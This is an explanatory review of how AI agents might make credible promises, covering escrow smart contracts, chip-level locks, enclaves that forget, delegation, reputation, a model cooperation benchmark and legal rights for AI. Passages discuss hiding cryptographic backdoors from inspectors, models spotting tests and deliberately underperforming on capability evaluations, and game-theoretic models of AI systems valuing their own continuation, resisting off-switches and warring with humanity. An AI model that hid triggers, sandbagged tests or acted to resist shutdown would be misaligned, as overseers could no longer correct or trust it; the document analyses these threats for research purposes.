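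One reader asked whether building such an arbitrator would amount to creating a single dominant system. Leskelä's arbitrator would have no goals of its own, but the agents would have to be sure of that before giving it far more computing power than any of them had. They would therefore have to predict an opaque network again, this time one more powerful than they are.

### Chains of trust

Agents might avoid needing a central arbitrator by vouching for one another. In Leskelä's example, A can trust B because they share many components, but it cannot trust C, whose design is very different. B can trust C because they share a history. A and C could then verify their agreements through B.

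Reliability falls with each link in the chain. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that B's assurance about C is reliable and, if it is, a 90 per cent chance that C keeps its promise. If A assumes that C will break its promise whenever B's assurance is unreliable, A should put the chance that C keeps its promise at 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The table extends this calculation to longer chains.

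| Reliability of each link | 2 links | 5 links | 10 links | Longest chain with a chance above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 3 links |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 6 links |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 68 links |

A second opinion can make up for some of this loss. Suppose A initially thinks C is equally likely to be trustworthy or not, and that any agent assessing C judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. One favourable report raises A's confidence in C to 90 per cent, and two independent ones raise it to almost 99 per cent. But if A trusts both agents because they resemble A, they may also resemble each other. In that case, if C can fool one, it can probably fool the other, so the second report adds little.

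Leskelä thinks that trust is largely transitive, at least in a general sense. Whether A can trust C because B does depends largely on why B trusts C. If C has kept its promises to B because it values future business with B, it has no similar reason to keep a promise to A.

B may also have a reason to vouch too readily. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula for dividing the gains from cooperation that rewards agents for connecting others. If A and C can gain 12 by cooperating, but only through B, the formula gives each of the three agents 4. If B collects its 4 as soon as the deal is made, it profits even if C later breaks its promise. A should therefore make B's payment depend on whether C keeps its promise. Leskelä calls the idea a rough sketch and thinks its connection to realistic situations is shaky.

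### Whether capability favours the inspector or the concealer

Leskelä considers it a fundamental question how the effort needed to hide one's intentions carefully compares with the effort needed to detect that someone has hidden them. The concealer has a large advantage when a backdoor relies on cryptography. Suppose an inspector can find a trigger only by trying every possible key. An inspector with a thousand times more computing power can try a thousand times as many keys, but the concealer can offset this by making the key ten bits longer, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 1,024. An arbitrator could therefore buy far more computing power without improving its chances of finding the trigger.

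Most reasons for breaking a promise would not have this protection. If B's network has learned in training to do whatever benefits it most, no secret key hides this, and a more capable inspector can construct more realistic tests and notice subtler signs. However, a more capable B will also be better at recognising tests. Which effect is larger probably depends on the gap in ability between the two systems, and an inspector much less capable than B would have little reason to trust its conclusions.

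B's willingness to cooperate may matter more than either side's ability. If B wants A to believe it, its principal can let others supply the random numbers for training, keep a full record and give an inspector access throughout. These steps would remove the best ways to hide something in the network before anything was hidden. This would be much harder for a network that already exists, because its principal would have to prove how it was trained or train a new one under supervision. Proofs are already slow for a single reply based on a long record, and training a large network takes vastly more computation.

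## Automatic devices, hardware locks and delegates

If A cannot predict what B's network will do, B could use something simpler to carry out the promise. For example, once the driver had thrown away his steering wheel, his opponent had to predict only the car. Leskelä suggests that a mechanism can be simple enough for outsiders to understand completely, even if they don't understand the agent that built it.

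### Automatic retaliation

Leskelä's main example is the automated Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, which she presumes sensor readings alone could trigger. An American planner who knew about such a system would not have had to ask whether Soviet leaders would still see a reason to retaliate after their country was destroyed.

A device like this can express only a crude commitment, with one condition and one response. Leskelä thinks most interesting contracts could not be built into one at all. The device also responds the same way when something happens that its builders did not foresee. She notes that unexpected details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons. If a fully automatic system had a 1 per cent chance each year of mistaking something harmless for an attack, it would have a 26 per cent chance of firing by mistake within 30 years (1 −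 0.99^30).

The builders could require two sensors to agree. If the sensors' false alarms were independent, the chance of both giving one in the same year would be 0.01 per cent. But if each sensor detected a real attack 95 per cent of the time, both would detect it 90 per cent of the time, so the threat would be less certain. The same freak weather might also fool both sensors. Leskelä adds that choosing the right trigger requires a good understanding of the other side's behaviour, which may be harder to get when that side is an unfamiliar AI system.

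The agent that installed the device may also be able to prepare a way around it. Suppose B builds a machine that will destroy B's database if B attacks A. Even if A inspects the machine and confirms that it works, B will lose no data if it has hidden a copy elsewhere.

### A payment between two agents

Software can handle more complicated conditions. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single owner can rewrite it, and a smart contract is a program that runs on one. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, explain that the creator of a smart contract can't control how it runs once it is deployed, and that on most blockchains anyone can read the contract. An AI agent can use a smart contract to bind itself publicly, just as a person can.

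Suppose A wants to buy a data file from B for 8. The file is worth 12 to A and 3 to B. If A pays first, B might send nothing, and if B sends the file first, A might not pay. An escrow contract solves this by holding the money until the trade is complete. One design that Landis and Schwartzbach analyse works as follows:

1. A deposits the price of 8 in the contract.
2. B sends A the file directly.
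3. A either accepts the file, and the contract pays B, or disputes the delivery and adds a deposit of 8.
4. If A disputes, B can give up, and the contract returns all the money to A. Otherwise B contests the dispute and also deposits 8.
5. If B contests, the contract asks an outside source, which programmers call an oracle, who is telling the truth. The winner gets the price and its own deposit, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

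Suppose the oracle is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If A receives the right file and accepts it, A gains 12 − 8 = 4. If A instead claims that the file never arrived, B will contest the claim, because B expects to gain 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 = 6.4 by doing so. A keeps the file but has a 90 per cent chance of losing both the price and its deposit, so its expected payoff is 12 − 0.9 × 16 = −2.4, which is 6.4 less than if it had accepted the file.

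B has no reason to cheat either. If it sent nothing, A would dispute, and B would lose 6.4 on average by contesting. B therefore sends the file, A accepts it, and nobody needs to consult the oracle. When the deposits equal the price *x* and the oracle's error rate is γ, a lie costs *x*(1 − 2γ), which falls to zero if the oracle is no better than a coin toss.

### Where the contract gets its facts

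The blockchain ensures that the contract follows its rules, but the contract relies on the oracle to report whether the file arrived, so a dishonest trader has a reason to influence the oracle. If B had sent nothing and contested A's dispute, a ruling in B's favour would turn a loss of 8 into a gain of 8, so B would pay up to 16 for that ruling. An oracle that is honest about small trades might not be honest about a trade worth a billion dollars.

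*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that a commitment can be fully credible even when its inputs misrepresent the world. In one example, two cars approaching a junction run programs that obey a shared signal. When the signal tells one car to stop and the other to proceed with caution, the second car's owner gets a payoff of 6 if the car obeys and 7 if it drives fast. The owner cannot change the program without the other side noticing. But if the owner can make the car misread "caution" as "fast", the owner gains 1 while the program still runs exactly as committed.

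Another escrow design avoids the oracle. B first publishes a hash of the file, then submits the file through the contract. If A disputes the delivery, the contract hashes the submitted file and compares the result with the published hash. This works only for digital goods, and it proves only that B delivered the file it had hashed, which could still be full of errors.

Good behaviour is hard to describe in code, which also limits what a contract can promise. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose that agents agree in advance to give each other fixed shares of whatever they earn, so that the contract need not prescribe any actions. In the investment example, suppose A and B each agree to hand over 30 per cent. If A invests and B keeps its promise, B gets 7 from its own earnings and 3 from A's, for a total of 10. If B breaks its promise, it gets only 70 per cent of 14, or 9.8. A can therefore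 invest safely, although the contract doesn't mention data or define betrayal. However, the contract depends on accurate records of what each agent earned, and B would profit by hiding some of its income.

### What deployed contracts have taught

People and trading programs already use blockchain commitments with large sums at stake, which has exposed weaknesses that a theoretical model might miss. Sun and colleagues describe how the operators who decide the order of transactions can profit from seeing them first. Suppose A deploys a program that will buy an asset at any price up to 10, and the current price is 8. An operator who reads the program can buy the asset at 8 and sell it to A for 10, without either side breaking a commitment.

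Auctions have a similar problem. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10 and 6, the winner should pay 6, but an auctioneer who can see the bids may add a false bid of 9.9 to make the winner pay that instead. Hiding the bids would help, but Sun and colleagues caution that privacy technology can slow a system down and restrict the contracts it can express.

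They also found that most deployed systems relied on monitoring and penalties instead of cryptographic proofs of correct behaviour. A deposit large enough to deter cheating in ordinary trades may be far too small to deter it when a rare opportunity arises. Sun and colleagues mention an attack that exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

A further problem arises when agents can read each other's contracts, because an agent can make its own contract depend on another's. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the secret letters in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Suppose an enemy could read the letters and had already ordered its submarines to attack if the letters called for retaliation. A prime minister who ordered retaliation as a deterrent would then cause the attack.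 By committing first, the prime minister could have put the enemy in the same position.

The hash-based escrow is vulnerable to this kind of manoeuvre if both traders can deploy further contracts. Suppose A and B each add a deposit of 3, which a trader loses if the hash shows it was at fault. Before the trade, B deploys a contract that will submit the wrong file unless A binds itself to dispute the right one. If A refuses, B's contract submits the wrong file, and A disputes it, gets its money back and ends up with 0. If A agrees, it gets the right file but loses its deposit for making a false complaint, and ends up with 12 − 8 − 3 = 1. A therefore agrees, although an honest trade would have given it 4.

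B earns no more than it would from an honest trade, so it would do this only if it wanted to harm A. Raising the deposit above 4 would make A better off refusing. But Landis and Schwartzbach note that the original version of the design also lets the seller submit garbage, and the threat then works with a deposit of any size. The escrow with an oracle resists such attacks, partly because the oracle might accept A's false complaint and make B pay for it. A computer can efficiently check whether a contract has this weakness when there are two agents who can see each other's moves, but with more agents the problem is intractable in general.

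A smart contract is good at holding a buyer to a payment, because the buyer cannot stop the contract once it has the money. This is a drawback if circumstances change. If the buyer discovered after accepting a file that the seller had stolen it, the contract would already have paid the seller. The parties could write exceptions into the contract, but each would rely on another outside source of information, which someone might corrupt.

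### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

A smart contract controls only what the blockchain records, so it cannot stop B's owner from training a more powerful system. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building such a restriction into AI chips. They would put each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could permanently disable the chip.

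The owner could use this "guarantee processor" to make a pledge that even the owner cannot revoke:

1. The owner chooses a rule that the processor can check, such as a limit on the amount of computation used to train any one model, and sets an end date.
2. Until that date, the processor blocks any operation that would break the rule.
3. The chips give other parties signed evidence that the rule is in force, in much the same way as an attestation.
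4. The owner renews the pledge well before it expires. If it has promised to renew a one-year pledge three months early, its rivals will have three months' warning if it does not.

Training a large model takes many chips, so no chip can enforce such a limit by checking only its own work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each processor attach a signed receipt to its results, showing how much computation went into them. If the limit is 10 units and three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 units to a result, the next chip receives receipts for 9 units and can add only one more. An owner could then prove to a rival that a model was below the limit without revealing the exact total or the model itself.

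Two rivals may each be willing to make a pledge only if the other does. Petrie and colleagues think this condition would be hard to build into the chips, so they suggest that the rivals take turns pledging some of their chips. Each can stop if the other does, so if each has 100,000 chips and pledges 10,000 at a time, the one that goes first risks having at most 10,000 more chips under the rule than its rival.

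Whether a temporary pledge is enough depends on what it restricts. In the example of preventive war, a one-year promise by state A not to demand more territory would not help B, because A would be stronger when the promise expired. But suppose A's growing strength came from training better AI systems, and A locked its chips to prevent that training. B could then wait, since it could still fight at the original odds if A failed to renew the lock. A would have a reason to keep renewing, because it could expect 20 from a war and 35 from the proposed settlement. This would work only if the warning period gave B enough time to act.

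The pledges could be more detailed than an automatic device allows. Petrie and colleagues describe rules that would let a model run only with certain safeguards, or stop its training if it scored too highly on a test of dangerous abilities. But the processor can enforce only rules that its owner can state precisely. It could count computations, but it could not enforce a rule as vague as "train only safe models". A rule based on a test is also weak if a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose, a problem that Petrie and colleagues consider very difficult and unsolved.

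An owner could also get around a pledge by using chips without the lock, so its rivals would need to know about all its large stocks of chips. Developers need to be able to update the processor's own software to fix security flaws, but anyone who can do so might also be able to remove the rule. Making the part that protects the rule impossible to update would close this loophole, but Petrie and colleagues note that this part would then have to be correct from the start, which is quite difficult. Nobody could lift a harmful rule before the end date either, so a short term with frequent renewals is safer for the owner than a long one.

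When Petrie and colleagues published their proposal in April 2025, only parts of the technology existed. AI chips could already encrypt their work and provide some evidence of what they were running, but not yet for workloads spread across several chips. Researchers had also built a prototype on existing hardware that allowed a model to be tested without the developer revealing the model or the evaluator revealing the test. Building an enclosure that could withstand a determined state still required research. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and describe the individual mechanisms as rough sketches.

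### Agents that can forget

Hardware can also enforce an agent's promise about what it will remember. Under an escrow contract, A could not tell whether B's file was worth 8. A would want to look at the file before paying, but would then no longer need to buy it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, argue that AI agents could escape it by committing to forget what they have seen.

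A could send a copy of its agent into an enclave, the isolated part of a computer that can issue attestations. B would check that the enclave's program would release only the agent's decision, then load the file there. The agent would read the file and either buy it or decline. If it declined, the enclave would erase the file and the agent's memory of it, and A would learn only that its agent had declined.

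Even the decision reveals something about the file. If A could send its agent back a thousand times with a different yes-or-no question each time, it could learn a thousand bits of the file. Schlegel and Sun point to "one-time programs", which run once and then delete their secrets.

Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. In another of their examples, a shop sells the same product to the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, it will charge 0.3 on that day, then 0.6 on the second if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Customers know that buying will raise the next day's price, so only those with valuations above 0.6 buy on the first day. They pay 0.9 in total, while those with valuations between 0.3 and 0.6 buy only on the second day, for 0.3. The shop's average revenue is 0.4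 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.45.

If the shop visibly forgets each customer overnight, it charges 0.5 on both days. Half the customers buy on both days, so the shop averages 0.5 in revenue per customer. It earns more by forgetting because customers no longer need to hide how much they would pay. A promise not to use the information would have the same effect, but only if customers believed it.

Schlegel and Sun apply the same idea to bargaining that drags on because each side wants to seem stubborn. A buyer values a rug at $12,000 and offers $4,000, while the seller values it at $2,000 and asks for $10,000. Each thinks the other might never compromise, so even flexible traders pretend to be stubborn and wait. In equilibrium, each gets on average no more than the $2,000 they would get by giving in immediately. Together they can expect $4,000 of the $10,000 that an immediate sale would be worth,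 and they lose the rest to delay.

Suppose the seller can see that the buyer keeps forgetting how long they have been bargaining. Waiting cannot wear the buyer down, because every moment seems like the first to the buyer. Schlegel and Sun describe an equilibrium in which the seller accepts $4,000 right away. This avoids the delay, but the buyer gets $8,000 of the $10,000 gain, so forgetting has strengthened the buyer's position, as throwing away the steering wheel does in a game of chicken. Schlegel and Sun consider only the case in which one side can forget. If both could, they might race to forget first.

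They also suggest that two countries could let inspectors examine each other's secret weapons, agree on who would win a war, and then forget the details. This might prevent wars caused by private information, though not the preventive war between A and B.

Credible forgetting covers only promises about information, but many valuable deals depend on such promises. Running AI models in enclaves is also practical. Schlegel and Sun put the loss of speed at no more than 7 per cent on one type of Nvidia chip. The main way to defeat credible forgetting is to get the information out before the enclave deletes it. A could try this with a side-channel attack, and B might never find out. Deletion can also cause trouble later. If A's agent bought the file and A then suspected that B had delivered a different one, A would have no record of the original unless the enclave had kept at least its hash.

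### Delegates with different goals

A principal can also commit by appointing an agent whose goals differ from its own, which economists call strategic delegation. Leskelä cites work by the economists Fershtman and Judd in which a manager's job is to keep a company in the market, whatever its profits. The manager responds differently to a new competitor than the company's owner would.

Suppose one firm controls a market that another is considering entering. If the second firm enters, the first can either share the market or start a price war.

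| | Rival stays out | Rival enters, firm shares the market | Rival enters, firm starts a price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Rival's profit | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Firm's market share | 100% | 50% | 80% |

The owner might threaten a price war, but once the rival had entered, the owner would get 5 by sharing the market and only 2 by fighting. The rival therefore ignores the threat and enters. If the owner instead hires a manager whose pay depends only on market share, the manager will fight, because the firm gets 80 per cent of the market by fighting and only 50 per cent by sharing. The rival would then lose 2 by entering, so it stays out, and the owner gets 10.

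The manager doesn't have to ignore profits completely. If the manager's pay were the firm's profit plus 0.2 for each percentage point of market share, the manager would earn 5 + 10 = 15 by sharing the market and 2 + 16 = 18 by fighting. Any reward above 0.1 per point would make the manager fight.

A delegate can carry out a commitment that covers more situations than an automatic device can, because it can use judgement. The manager can respond to a discount or an advertising campaign that the owner never thought of. But the manager may use that judgement to pursue the wrong goal. If the rival entered by mistake, or was too strong to drive out, the manager would still start a price war and the owner would get 2 instead of 5. The owner gains from hiring the manager only if the chance that the rival enters anyway is below 62.5 per cent, the point at which 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* equals 5.

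The owner could also secretly offer the manager a bonus to share the market. Once the rival has entered, the owner would gain from doing this, because a price war would cost the owner 3. A rival who expects this will enter. Leskelä reports that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer made the same point about delegates in general, that the process of committing them to their modified goals must already be credible. Otherwise the original problem returns, because others must believe the principal's promise not to change the delegate's instructions. Appointing a second delegate to guard those instructions doesn't solve this, because the principal could change the second delegate's instructions too.

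AI delegates make part of this problem easier. A rival usually cannot see a manager's private arrangements with the owner, but an attestation could cover an AI agent's prompts as well as its weights. However, Leskelä observes that a delegate may be no easier to understand than its principal if the two differ only in their goals. She suggests training a delegate for one particular negotiation and letting the other side watch the training. But she expects that carrying out the resulting agreement would require a more generally capable agent, whose behaviour would again be hard to predict.

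Leskelä also suggests that agents could combine approaches to make up for the weaknesses of each. For example, B's principal could run a delegate on chips locked so that the principal could not change the delegate's instructions until the data were due. A would then have to trust the makers of the chips, instead of the principal, to keep the instructions fixed, and would still have to predict what the delegate would do.

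## Enforcement by reputation, contract and law

A locked chip prevents its owner from breaking a promise, but most promises between people and companies are enforced less strictly. A supplier could keep a customer's money and send no goods, but the customer could then take its business elsewhere, warn others or sue. If B expects a similar response, it may send A the data even though it would gain more today by betraying A.

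### When two agents will meet again

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. After each round there is a probability δ of another. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round.

The expected number of rounds, including the current one, is 1/(1 − δ). If both keep cooperating, B can expect 2/(1 − δ) in total. If B defects now, it gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, and it can expect δ/(1 − δ) later rounds. Cooperating is at least as good when:

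2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. If δ is 0.8, B can expect 10 from cooperating and 7 from defecting. If δ is 0.3, it can expect about 2.9 from cooperating and 3.4 from defecting.

Neither player has to read the other's code or install a device, but cooperation isn't guaranteed. If each expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating. Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round will be the last. If they knew, B would have nothing to lose by defecting in that round, so A would defect too. With no later cooperation to protect, both would also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first.

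Retaliation also fails when the stakes rise sharply. With δ at 0.8, B can expect four more rounds and would lose 1 in each, so retaliation deters B only if it gains no more than 4 by defecting. Suppose the payoffs in one round are ten times as large, and later rounds return to normal. B would then gain 10 by defecting, and δ would have to be at least 10/11, or about 0.91, to deter it. B could therefore keep its word in a hundred small deals and break it in the first large one. Steadily growing stakes would be less of a problem, because B would have a more valuable future to protect.

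A more serious failure occurs if one successful betrayal could end the game. Suppose there is a probability *s* that B's defection leaves A unable to respond, and that B then gets 3 in every later round. Otherwise, A retaliates and B gets 1. After defecting, B can expect 1 + 2*s* in each later round instead of 2, so cooperation requires:

(1 − 2*s*) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

If δ is 0.8, *s* must be at most 0.375. If *s* is above 1/2, no value of δ is high enough, and a longer future makes betrayal more attractive.

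### Reputation and changing names

If B meets each partner only once, other agents have to punish B for betraying a partner. To do so, they must hear about the betrayal, believe the report and recognise B when they meet it.

Recognizing an AI system is difficult because it can easily change its name. If agents trust newcomers, an agent that defects and returns under a new name each round gets a payoff of 3 every time, while an honest agent gets 2. Others would soon stop trusting newcomers.

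Charging for each new name can solve this. If a name costs *c*, an agent that defects gains 1 now but must pay *c* if there is another round, so it does at least as well by staying honest when δ*c* is at least 1. With δ at 0.8, the name must cost at least 1.25. An honest newcomer would pay up to 5, because it can expect 10 from cooperating and 5 from mutual defection. A fee between 1.25 and 5 would therefore work, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

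If B can be copied, its reputation depends on how the copies are named. If they all share one name, a betrayal by any copy damages the reputation of all, which gives B's principal a strong reason to control them. If each copy has its own name, the principal can use one for a profitable betrayal and then discard it. A principal could also build a good record with one model and then run a worse one under the same name. And if A loses its memory when a session ends, it may not remember that B betrayed it.

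A more permanent solution is to attach the reputation to a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding. Someone checks the identity of the person or company responsible for an agent, then links it to the agent's actions. The identity need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when someone has a legal claim. Identity binding would make it harder to use many false identities at once. Chan and colleagues cite a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and creating fake accounts to stream them.

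Agents could also carry certificates from outside auditors, but a certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from buying one.

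### What language models do when someone enforces cooperation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well several kinds of enforcement work on language models. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above; a trust game like the investment example, except that betrayal paid 20 instead of 14; a three-player public goods game; and a game in which two players each name a price and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. In the unmodified games, which the models played only once, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of these games.

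Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms:

- Repetition. The same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and could see what had happened in the last three rounds.
- Reputation. Players changed partners every round but could see their new partner's recent record. In a second version, they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation. Players could let a mediator choose for them, following a plan they had all seen. For example, it might cooperate if everyone used it and otherwise defect.
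- Contracts. Players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma might require a player who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. The defector would then get 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator would get 2 instead of 0. Each player would therefore do better by cooperating, whatever the other did.

The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts, and voted on which to use. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

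| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation had the best averages, but the margins of error for mediation and repetition overlap. In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, although Tewolde and colleagues proved only a weaker result for the simpler version of reputation.

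Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, even though the models could see each other's records. The models seem to have placed little trust in partners with good records, since they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet. Seeing more of the history did not help either. In theory it should, because someone who sees only A's latest move may mistake A for a cheat when A was refusing to cooperate with a known cheat.

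The models were fairly good at designing enforcement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the contracts they proposed made cooperation the best choice whatever the other player did. The trust game, which is the closest to B's promise, was harder. There, 83 per cent of Claude's contracts made cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models. One good proposal was often enough, because the players could all vote for it.

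Enforcement was built into the experiment. When a model owed a payment under a contract, the software deducted it from the model's score. The mediator always followed its published plan, and no player could change its name, hide its winnings or attack the mediator. The results show that many current models would cooperate if they had reliable enforcement, but not that powerful AI systems could obtain it. This limitation does not apply to repetition, which works without anyone enforcing an agreement.

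### Whether an AI system can make a contract

Parties to a contract usually rely on courts to enforce it, but an AI agent has no legal personhood. According to Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law treats AI systems as their creators' property, with no rights or duties of their own. If an AI made a contract in its own name, the other party could refuse to perform without penalty. The AI's owner could also take whatever the AI earned, forbid the deal or delete the AI.

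In law, B's promise therefore matters only if it counts as the promise of a person or company. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular principal. This evidence is often missing today. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9 per cent of organisations give their agents separate identities, while 45.6 per cent let them share access keys. If ten agents share a key, the record of its use doesn't show which of them made the promise.

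It can also be unclear whether the agent had permission to make the promise. Suppose B's principal lets it offer discounts of up to 10 per cent, and B hires another agent that offers A 30 per cent. Otsuka and colleagues explain that each agent in such a chain should pass on no more authority than it received, but they found no standard in use for checking a chain with several links.

An April 2026 review found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk but doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. The United States had no federal law on AI identity, and Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposed no binding obligations. Courts can still apply general rules to the people and companies behind an agent, but it is unclear how they will treat a promise that no human saw.

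Where a court does hold B's principal responsible, damages can make the promise credible. In the investment example, A gets 10 if B keeps its promise and 0 if B betrays A, so a court might order B's principal to pay A 10. If the probability of that order is *c*, then ignoring legal costs, betrayal is worth 14 − 10*c* to the principal, which is less than the 10 from keeping the promise when *c* is above 40 per cent. But if the principal had only 3 that a court could seize, betrayal would be worth at least 11, even if A was certain to win.

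A contract with the user, who is the agent's principal, has another advantage. Chan and colleagues note that a user can escape a commitment built into an agent's weights by shutting the agent down, but shutting it down would not cancel the user's own legal debts.

### What a sanction could take from an AI system

If an AI system has no principal, or its principal cannot control it, a court would have to deter the system itself. A system that owns nothing cannot pay a fine. A court could threaten to order its deletion, but Salib and Goldstein argue that this threat would do little more to deter the system if it already expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it.

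Suppose B values staying in operation at 10 but thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its owner will soon replace it anyway. Certain deletion would then lower its expected value by only 1, which is not enough to deter a betrayal worth 4. If B thought the chance of replacement was 10 per cent, the same threat would lower its expected value by 9, which is enough to deter the betrayal. Deleting one copy may also matter little to a system with a thousand other copies that share its goals. The threat would not deter a system that doesn't care whether it continues to exist.

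Another response is to take back what the system gained, which Chan and colleagues call a rollback. For example, two users could agree to reverse a payment if an independent monitor found that one of their agents had manipulated the other. American law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Rollbacks work for money but not for secrets, because nobody can make B's customers forget data that B has sold them. People may also become careless if they expect someone to reverse their mistakes.

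### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems with human-level abilities the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Corporations, which are also not human, already have these rights. The proposal's main aim is to prevent a war between AI systems and humanity, which Salib and Goldstein model as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
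|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

They first consider a simpler right, which would protect AI systems from deletion but still let humans make them work. The systems would have to get more than 1,000 by obeying, or they would prefer to fight. Humans would have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the systems alone. If attacking an opponent who doesn't fight back is worth 5,000, humans can give the systems 1,500 and keep 3,500. But if the attack is worth only 3,999, no division meets both conditions. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since they would give something up every day they honored it.

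Trade could avoid this difficulty because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system inventing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court could enforce a bargain of that size, and the two sides could make many such bargains. If each bargain gives each side 3, after 1,667 of them each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Each side then has a reason to keep its promises and to preserve the courts that enforce them.

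This calculation gives distant bargains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just require more bargains, but beyond a certain discount rate, no number of bargains is enough. If there is a probability δ of another bargain after each one, the expected value of all of them is 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. If δ were 0.999, trade would be worth 3,000, less than attacking. The argument could still work if bargains were very frequent or very valuable, but it depends on how the value of future trade compares with the potential gains from war.

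Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, the best response to an attack is to attack, which yields 1,000 instead of 0. Each side will therefore trade only if it expects the other to trade. Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies associated trade with peace as with conflict, and an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Neither involved a party whose abilities might grow as quickly as an AI system's.

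The proposal has other difficulties. An AI system could spend its property on becoming more powerful, which would increase its chance of winning a war. The system's current owner would no longer be entitled to all of its earnings, so the owner might oppose the change even if everyone else gained. And property would deter a system from breaking a promise only if courts could find and seize that property. A system that broke a promise might transfer its money to a copy of itself under a different name before the other party won its case.

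The case for these rights is simpler for ordinary promises between AI systems. If B could own money, it could pay a deposit or damages, and A would not need to find a human responsible for B. But the law would also have to decide which copies counted as B. If every copy were a separate legal person, each could promise the same money to a different creditor.

### Promises too large for a court

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that humans and AI systems could not use a contract to promise never to attack each other. If one side broke the promise and won, there might be no court left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody left to bring it. More generally, the parties to a contract cannot credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institution that enforces it.

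In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that AI systems and humanity would find it especially hard to make credible agreements about war, partly because AI systems would be a rising power, like state A in the example of preventive war. He expects power to shift as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps faster if AI systems begin to improve themselves. He thinks sudden jumps in ability would be especially dangerous, because rational parties may be able to adjust a settlement to gradual changes but not to abrupt ones.

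His evidence for sudden jumps is that some models' scores on certain tests rose abruptly as training increased. But he points out that nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war, so a jump in scores need not mean a jump in the chance of winning.

Some agreements would change the balance of power. Humans might want AI systems to accept an off-switch, but a system that agreed would be less able to resist the next demand. An agreement that let a system improve itself would have the opposite effect. In both cases, it is hard to find a compromise that leaves the balance unchanged.

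Goldstein also considers how the two sides might limit a war once it had begun. He gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. If one side thinks the other will show restraint with probability *p*, it can expect 0.4*p* from restraint and 0.1 + 0.2*p* from total war. Restraint is therefore better when *p* is above one half.

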